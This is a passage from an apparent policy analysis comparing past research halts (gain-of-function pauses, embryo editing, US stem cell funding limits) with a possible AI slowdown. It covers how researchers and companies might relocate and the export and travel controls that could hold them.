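The dates do not support some critics' claim that work forbidden in America moved to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, won its NIH grant to study bat coronaviruses in the spring of 2014, months before the pause, and passed about $600,000 to the Wuhan institute over five years. In 2016 NIH officials asked whether the experiments fell under the pause and decided they did not, because the engineered viruses were built on a bat virus that was not known to infect people. NIH also required the researchers to stop and report if a new virus grew more than ten times as well as the original.

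Critics have evidence that the work went too far. In one experiment, an engineered virus made mice with a human receptor sicker than the original virus did. NIH said in 2021 that EcoHealth had failed to report this promptly, which EcoHealth disputes. The Wuhan institute did not hand over laboratory records that NIH had requested, and HHS barred it from American funding for ten years. The White House's 2025 executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* accuses the Biden administration of approving NIH funding for risky research.

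However, the viruses in the American-funded studies were only distant relatives of the one that causes COVID-19, so those particular experiments could not have produced it (Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024)). Early cases also clustered around a market that sold live animals. Fierce Biotech's *Trump's new executive order targets gain-of-function research, citing unsupported 'lab leak' theory* overstates the case by calling the theory unsupported, since the FBI and the CIA both lean towards a laboratory origin, though the CIA has little confidence in its judgement. Other American agencies lean towards an animal source. A Senate hearing in July 2026 did not clarify the matter, because Anthony Fauci, who had led the NIH institute that funded the grant, declined to answer dozens of questions (AP's *Fauci repeatedly invokes the Fifth Amendment in a contentious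 Senate committee hearing* (2026)).

Whatever started the pandemic, the grant is poor evidence that the pause drove research abroad. It shows that a halt can miss work because of how the halt is defined. Officials had to guess in advance whether an experiment was "reasonably anticipated" to make a virus more dangerous, and here the experiment gave a result they had not expected.

### The rules since May 2025

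President Trump signed the executive order on 5 May 2025, one day before a stricter Biden-era policy was due to take effect, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order gave officials 120 days to write a replacement, but they took more than fourteen months to produce the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

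It bans federal funding for research that risks any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or reviving an extinct one, if the consequences for society could be serious. It also bans funding for life sciences research in "countries of concern". Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose their grants and be barred from federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

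The policy is meant to close the gap left by private funding. An institution that takes any federal life sciences money must report its potentially dangerous experiments every year, even those that somebody else pays for. Institutions that take none are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, and according to a footnote, stopping all such research would need a new law. Researchers can also still switch techniques. They may design a dangerous organism on a computer unless a country, institution or person of concern is involved, though the ban applies once someone plans to make the organism.

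The halt has also stopped work that few people would call dangerous. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis, a slow-spreading, treatable disease. Lipsitch said the policy could be too permissive or too restrictive. The American Society for Microbiology (now ASM) warned that the policy would weaken the response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Agencies were supposed to issue detailed guidance by mid-November, but late that month Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes, still showed NIH's as pending.

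Scientists on suspended projects have therefore waited well over a year without knowing what research they may do. They can keep waiting, look for private money, or move to another country or field. Nobody has yet published figures on how many have done each. Tracking these scientists could help show whether a vague halt loses more staff than a clear one.

### Edited embryos

Heritable genome editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that the resulting child can pass on. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared it irresponsible to try this in a pregnancy before scientists had settled the safety questions and society had broadly agreed to it. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV.

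The biophysicist carried out the procedure in China, although Chinese guidelines forbade it. Investigators found that he had raised the money himself and that the ethical approval was forged. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. The editing tool, CRISPR, was cheap and well documented, and fertility clinics already had most of the other skills needed, so a small group of experts could not hold the technique back by agreeing among themselves.

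In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries called in *Nature* for governments to forbid heritable human genome editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years, after which each country would decide for itself. They included Paul Berg, who had led the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA. Governments never adopted a joint moratorium. In May 2025, three cell and gene therapy organisations called for a ten-year moratorium.

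National rules have done more than these appeals. When the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos for implantation, Russia's health ministry said it was too early. Since 2015, the US Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering such trials. The ban covers privately funded trials too, so a company that wants to run one has to get the law changed or go abroad. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Preventive, a San Francisco start-up, had been looking at countries that might allow the procedure, such as the United Arab Emirates. The company said it would proceed only if its research showed the method to be safe.

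Another start-up, Origin Genomics, is doing its groundwork at home in New York. It is testing its method for repairing faulty genes on cells and hopes to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks (Stein, 2026, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*). Such laboratory research is legal in the United States if privately funded, so know-how for a banned procedure can grow inside the country that bans it. A company would have to go abroad only to perform the procedure.

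### Why some halts held

The way round a halt depends largely on what the halt is attached to.

| What the halt restricts | Likely way round it | Example from biology | Nearest equivalent in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of public money | Private money | Genentech's insulin work | Few, because companies pay for most frontier research |
| Work inside one country | Another country | Gilbert's month at Porton Down | Moving staff or training runs abroad |
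| A listed method or material | A different method | Synthetic insulin genes | Methods that stay below a limit on computing power |
| Those who promised to stop | Someone who made no promise | He Jiankui | A lab outside the agreement |

When American rules restricted federal money for embryonic stem cells, private donors and some states paid for part of the work. An AI limit based on training compute could be evaded in much the same way as rules on natural genes. Labs would have a strong reason to look for gains from post-training, or from letting a model use more computing power while it answers. OpenAI's researchers did something similar in August 2026, when they moved most of their experiments from the restricted Astra models to weaker ones. Such a change may be harmless, or it may defeat the purpose of the halt if the new method carries the same danger.

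The research pauses that held best, in 1974 and 2012, involved few laboratories. Similarly, only a few companies can train the strongest AI models, and most of their leaders know one another. But the best open-weight models are only months behind, and more developers can reach any given level of capability as computing gets cheaper. Gene cloning had also spread by 1978, four years after Berg's letter, when university groups and companies on both American coasts were racing to clone the same gene.

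The laboratories also depended on the same funder. NIH could stop a Dutch project as easily as one in Wisconsin, and in 1977 scientists in San Francisco threw away their clones rather than risk angering it. AI companies have no common funder, but they share suppliers, above all Nvidia for chips and TSMC, which manufactures them. A government could attach conditions to chips much as NIH attaches conditions to grants. Those conditions would not bind Chinese labs that train on Huawei's chips, and companies that already own large data centres could continue for a long time without new chips.

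Peer pressure is the hardest condition to carry over to AI. A virologist who broke the 2012 pause would have had to publish the result to get credit for it, which would have exposed the breach to the reviewers and colleagues on whom a career depends. He Jiankui gave himself away for much the same reason. More than 1,300 employees of AI labs signed "Pacing the Frontier", which suggests that many would disapprove of a company that cheated. However, a lab that secretly continued training could profit from the better model without describing how it was made. Its own staff would be the people most likely to know, and they would have a financial stake in the result.

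## Would AI researchers move to countries that impose no slowdown?

American biologists who worked on human embryonic stem cells came under restrictions that their colleagues in Britain, Israel and Singapore did not face. Scientists first isolated these cells, which can grow into any tissue in the body, in 1998, by a method that normally destroys an embryo. On 9 August 2001, President Bush limited federal funding to research on stocks of cells, called cell lines, that already existed. Research on newer lines remained legal, but scientists had to find private or state money for it, and federal money paid for most basic biomedical research at American universities. The limits lasted until March 2009, long enough to measure who left and what happened to the work.

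### Job offers and departures

Roger Pedersen, a well-known stem cell scientist, left the University of California for Britain in 2001. He blamed political uncertainty, though he had decided to go before Bush's announcement. Levine (2006), in *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research*, surveyed American scientists to find out whether others were likely to follow. In autumn 2005 he wrote to 1,033 stem cell scientists and got 365 usable replies. A few months later he put similar questions to biochemists and physiologists who did not use stem cells, and 1,029 replied.

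Among laboratory heads, 34 per cent of the stem cell scientists thought they would probably leave their institution within three or four years, compared with 21 per cent of the others. California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006) quotes a companion article in which Levine found that stem cell laboratory heads were 1.6 times as likely as the others to have received a job offer in the previous year, and 5.3 times as likely to have received one from abroad. About 12 per cent had offers from both home and abroad.

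A job offer is much weaker evidence than a move. Stem cells were fashionable, so employers would have wanted these scientists whatever Bush had done. Levine's better test compares scientists within the United States, where some states had their own restrictive laws. On a ten-point scale, stem cell scientists in those states rated their chance of leaving 1.1 points higher than their age, job security and field would predict.

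Few human embryonic stem cell researchers actually moved abroad. The addresses on their papers show a rise in such moves in 2003, but it was within the margin of error and soon reversed. Many could go to California instead, where voters in November 2004 approved $3 billion for stem cell research over ten years. Among the researchers who moved to another city, the share choosing California rose from about 5 per cent in 2003 to 12 per cent in 2006, even though lawsuits delayed the money.

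### The work moved more than the people

Research can shift abroad without anyone emigrating if scientists in other countries do more of it. Owen-Smith and McCormick's *An international gap in human ES cell research* (2006) found 132 articles published between November 1998 and the end of 2004 that used or created human embryonic stem cells. From 2002, articles from outside the United States clearly outnumbered American ones, though the American articles appeared in more influential journals on average and new American institutions kept entering the field. The gap might have opened even without Bush's 2001 limits on federal funding for this research, because other countries were already expanding their biology research. The paper did not compare stem cell research with another field to rule this out.

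*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) compared research on human embryonic stem cells with research on RNA interference, a way of switching genes off that American scientists had also discovered in 1998 but that nobody restricted. For each field, it counted the later papers that cited the founding papers, of which there were 16 for stem cells, and separated those with an American lead address from the rest. If the American share fell only for stem cells, the restrictions on stem cell research were the likely cause.

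American output over the whole period was 35 to 40 per cent below the expected level. Compared with work abroad, it was 59 per cent lower in 2002 and 2003 and 29 per cent lower from 2004 to 2007, and by 2007 the difference was too small to detect. Scientists at elite universities recovered almost completely after finding other funding. Output of papers with foreign co-authors also fell less. Little of the state funding had arrived when the recovery began.

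Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, found no significant loss over the decade as a whole. American scientists contributed to 34 per cent of the 1,847 papers on these cells, the same as their share in RNA interference. The two results are compatible, because only 42 papers came out in the first five years and a shortage then hardly affects the total. The larger losses were in countries that restricted the research itself, by law or custom:

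| Where the authors worked | Human embryonic stem cells, 1999–2010 | Other stem cells, 1999–2010 | RNA interference, 1998–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (limits on federal money) | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Ten restrictive countries, including Germany and Japan | 11% | 28% | 25% |
| 34 permissive countries, including Britain and China | 54% | 43% | 37% |

A legal limit on AI training would be closer to the German case than the American one, since private companies already pay for most frontier research. Even an effect as mild as the American one would be serious for a paused leader, because stem cell research took about six years to recover, while a follower in AI might need only seven to twelve months to catch up.

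Almost 30 per cent of American papers on these stem cells had a foreign co-author. American researchers in the field worked with partners in permissive countries 3.9 times as often as with partners in restrictive ones, compared with 1.5 times in other stem cell research. An AI researcher could likewise stay in San Francisco and advise a lab in London by video call. A slowdown that restricts only training runs on a country's own soil would still allow this.

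### BASF leaves for North Carolina

Companies can move too. In January 2012 the German chemical company BASF announced it would move its plant biotechnology headquarters from Limburgerhof, Germany, to Raleigh, North Carolina. According to DW's *Giving in?* (2012), a board member said that many European consumers, farmers and politicians did not accept genetically modified crops, so it made no business sense to keep investing in products only for that market.

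BASF's Limburgerhof site was to shrink from 157 employees to 11, and two smaller sites, in Germany and Sweden, were to close with the loss of 63 jobs (eFeedLink, 2012). Site Selection's *European Vacation* reported that 123 positions would go to North Carolina within two years. Some of the science stayed in Europe, because BASF kept research in Ghent and Berlin as well as Raleigh, according to Spudman's *BASF moving subsidiary & stopping GM development* (2012). These figures count positions, so they do not show how many of the German scientists moved to the United States. If a company moves a job and hires someone new to do it, the tacit know-how stays behind.

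BASF was following its customers, but an AI company that moved its research abroad to escape an American slowdown would probably want to keep its American customers. That gives the US government some power over it, because the government could ban US sales of any model trained abroad in breach of the limits. Without such a ban, a company could escape the slowdown and keep its revenue.

### Where AI researchers come from

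No public source lists the staff of the leading labs by nationality. Analysts usually look instead at researchers with papers accepted at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. MacroPolo, an American think tank, traced where these researchers earned their first degrees and where they worked, and treated them as roughly the top fifth of the field.

| Share of top AI researchers | 2019 | 2022 |
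|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | 47% |
| First degree in the United States | 20% | 18% |
| Working in China | 11% | 28% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 42% |

In 2022, 38 per cent of the top researchers at American institutions had a first degree from China and 37 per cent had one from the United States. These figures are four years old and probably describe universities better than frontier labs, which publish less.

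Most Chinese-educated AI researchers who came to the United States have stayed. The Carnegie Endowment followed up 100 of them from the 2019 sample who had been working at American institutions, and found in 2025 that 87 still were. But China now trains many researchers who never leave. The Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 researchers credited on DeepSeek's papers. More than half had studied and worked only in China, and about a quarter had spent time at an American institution.

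Some senior people have gone back to China. Yonghui Wu left Google DeepMind for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, early in 2025, and Shunyu Yao later left OpenAI for Tencent. A different researcher, also called Shunyu Yao, left Anthropic that year, partly in protest at its statements about China, but went to Google DeepMind.

Stanford's AI Index for 2026 reported that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, and by 80 per cent in the latest year alone. The number had therefore roughly halved before the latest year. Career databases often pick up recent moves late, so the latest fall may be exaggerated.

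In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visa petitions for workers outside the United States. The H-1B is the main route for skilled foreign workers, and foreign students already in the country could usually still switch to it without the fee. A lab that pays its researchers millions can afford $100,000, but most universities and small start-ups will hesitate to pay it. The number of new foreign students at American universities fell by 17 per cent that autumn, so labs will have fewer graduates to recruit in a few years. China, meanwhile, introduced a visa for young scientists and engineers that does not require a job offer.

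These changes mostly affect people who have not yet arrived. A student choosing where to apply has much weaker ties to California than a researcher who already has a job, a home and colleagues there.

### What would pull researchers abroad, and what would hold them

Frontier AI researchers depend far more on their equipment than stem cell biologists did, who needed an incubator, a supply of cells and a grant. Even in stem cell research, two-thirds of the articles that Owen-Smith and McCormick examined used cells from a single institute in Wisconsin. The United States has roughly seven to nine times as much AI computing power as China. A pretraining specialist who moved to a country with few large data centres could do little of their work there.

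Researchers don't have to be in the same country as the chips they use, though. American companies own or rent data centres across Europe, Asia and the Gulf, and an engineer can run a job on them from anywhere. If an American slowdown covered only data centres in the United States, researchers might need to move no further than their employer's London office to continue the restricted work. The American government could close that gap by applying the limits to American companies worldwide and refusing to license chip exports to countries that host that work.

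Money would be easier to find, as Thinking Machines Lab showed, and governments that want their own AI industry would presumably help. But a new lab has to buy chips and build a team, so during a pause of a few months, researchers who wanted to keep working on frontier models would have to join an existing lab abroad, such as Google DeepMind in London, Mistral in Paris or one of the Chinese labs.

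Colleagues matter at least as much as money when researchers decide whether to move. Levine asked laboratory heads what would most influence a move, and 37 per cent chose the strength of the network of collaborators at the new place, while 15 per cent chose state funding for their field. This preference would keep most AI researchers in the San Francisco area while their colleagues stay there, but it would also draw others away if a respected group left together.

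Politics and family ties also restrict where researchers would move. In *Science policy and the geographic preferences of stem cell scientists*, permissive policies predicted which countries scientists preferred, but China's appeal to American researchers was largely limited to members of the Chinese diaspora. That group is large in AI, according to MacroPolo's figures. Some of them have parents in China and could work there without a visa. But many have American spouses, children in American schools and unvested shares.

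Visa rules could force out researchers who want to stay. A worker on an H-1B visa who loses their job usually has up to 60 days to find another employer or leave the United States. If a paused lab laid off foreign researchers and its American rivals had also stopped hiring, some would have to leave. The government could prevent this by extending the 60 days for the length of the pause, and a lab could prevent it by keeping its foreign researchers employed.

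### Rules that follow a person

Export controls reach further than non-compete clauses, which do little once someone has left the jurisdiction of the courts that would enforce them. Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country (a "deemed export"). A chip company therefore needs a licence to show a Chinese engineer on a work visa the manufacturing details of an advanced chip, just as it would to send the documents to China. The rule does not cover citizens, permanent residents, refugees or published research.

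Most methods for training language models have not been on the list of controlled technology. To use the deemed export rule during a slowdown, a government would have to add them. Describing them precisely would be hard, since one useful insight may be a sentence long, and a broad description would cover much of foreign researchers' daily work. Nearly two-fifths of the top researchers at American institutions were educated in China, so labs would have to get thousands of licences or move those people off the work.

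In October 2022, as part of a set of limits on chip exports, the United States began requiring American citizens, permanent residents and anyone in the United States to get a licence before helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips. Helping without a licence was itself the offence, so the government did not have to show that anyone had passed on a secret.

Within days, American equipment makers withdrew staff from Chinese factories, and the Dutch company ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. The Wall Street Journal counted 43 American citizens among senior executives at 16 listed Chinese chip companies, who had to choose between their citizenship and their jobs. The equipment maker AMEC later listed its head, Gerald Yin, as a Chinese citizen in its annual report. China's chip industry kept advancing, but nobody can say how much faster it would have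 advanced with the Americans' help, because Washington restricted equipment at the same time.

A similar rule for a slowdown could bar Americans from helping anyone abroad to train a model above a certain size. It would cover Americans who emigrate as well as those who help someone in London by video call. It would not stop a Chinese or French researcher on a temporary visa from going home and doing the same work, because the rule would no longer apply to them once they left the United States.

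### China's travel limits

AI specialists at Alibaba, DeepSeek and other private companies in China needed official approval to travel abroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (May 2026). Earlier limits had applied mostly to state companies and sensitive research. Business Today's *China clamps down on overseas travel for top AI executives* (2026) reported that officials chose people by their importance to national technology priorities, not by job title alone.

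By late September the authorities had extended the requirement to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short trips. Newtalk's *怕都跑去美國？* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of Bloomberg's reporting, notes that the requirement is not a complete travel ban and that it is unclear whether it covers every restricted person's family. All these accounts rely on Bloomberg's anonymous sources, and none gives the number of people officials have refused.

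China's published rules are narrower. Since 15 September China can stop citizens from leaving if they have broken technology export rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security. Citizens who commit a crime against national security while abroad can be barred from leaving again for six months to three years after they return. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) also reports that China's internet regulator said people with legitimate reasons to travel need not worry. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* reports that separate rules in force since July restrict companies from sending technical staff across borders.

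China imposed these limits to keep know-how from reaching the United States, but during an American slowdown they could also discourage Chinese researchers there from going home. A researcher in California who is thinking of returning to keep working on large models now has to consider that the whole family may need permission for a holiday abroad. The limits may also drive people out of China. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026) summarises Bloomberg's conclusion that specialists with global ambitions may have to decide early in their careers whether to stay or leave, before they know enough for the state to stop them.

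### The case against holding people

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives everyone the right to leave any country, including their own. Governments may restrict this right by law where national security requires it, but a general travel ban on machine learning experts would be hard to justify that way. In the United States, the Supreme Court stopped the State Department in 1958 from refusing passports because of people's political associations. In 1981 it let the government revoke the passport of Philip Agee, a former CIA officer who was exposing American agents. That decision depended on what Agee was doing abroad, whereas most AI researchers who wanted to emigrate would only be taking a job.

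Exit controls also restrict people who want to leave for good reasons. If one country slowed AI development and another did not, a researcher in the second country might want to move to the first because they feared the models they were building. An exit ban would keep them working on those models.

One objection to controls is that they can drive away the people they are meant to keep. In 1950 the United States revoked the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology whom it suspected of being a communist. It then held him for five years, partly so that what he knew would go out of date. He returned to China in 1955 and, though his secrets were out of date, used his skills to lead its missile programme.

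The Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, prosecuted academics over undisclosed links with China, and several of the cases collapsed. In a survey of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, published in 2023, 61 per cent said they had thought about leaving the country. Far fewer may have left, but a slowdown that treated every Chinese-born researcher as a likely source of leaks would give the best of them a reason to go.

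If the US government required a licence to publish AI methods, someone would probably challenge the rule as an unlawful restraint on speech. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, sued in the 1990s over a similar requirement for encryption code. A panel of appeal judges ruled in his favour on those grounds in 1999. The full court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules before the court decided.

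The Australian Institute of International Affairs recommends that open societies offer better funding, a sense of public purpose and carefully designed research security instead of copying China's controls. That advice suits ordinary competition, but a slowdown takes away one incentive governments could offer, the chance to work on the strongest models. A restriction narrower than China's would be easier to justify. When they take the job, nuclear weapons designers accept lifelong limits on what they may disclose. If Congress passed a temporary law requiring a paid waiting period for the best-informed AI researchers, it could also require them to get a licence for work abroad.

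### One country or all of them

If the United States slowed down alone, researchers could go to London, Paris or Beijing. Britain would probably attract more of them than China, since it has a leading lab, the same language and no exit controls. Britain is also an ally, so the US government would worry less about losing researchers to it than to China, though a model built in London could be just as dangerous as one built in California.

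If the United States, China and Britain all slowed down together, a researcher who wanted to continue would need a country that had stayed out of the agreement and had enough chips. The United Arab Emirates is one of the few candidates, because American companies are helping to build a very large data centre campus there. But such countries depend on American chips, and the Emirates also depends on American partners, so the countries in the agreement could insist that they join. That would leave only secret projects. A researcher who joined one would have to give up publishing, work with a small group of colleagues and risk prosecution at home, which is a much worse offer than a job at a famous lab.

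A joint slowdown would also make each person who left more valuable. A country outside the agreement would start far behind, with few experienced people of its own, and a small team that knew how to run large training jobs could save it years. If only one country slowed down, the labs most likely to hire its people would already have much of the same knowledge.
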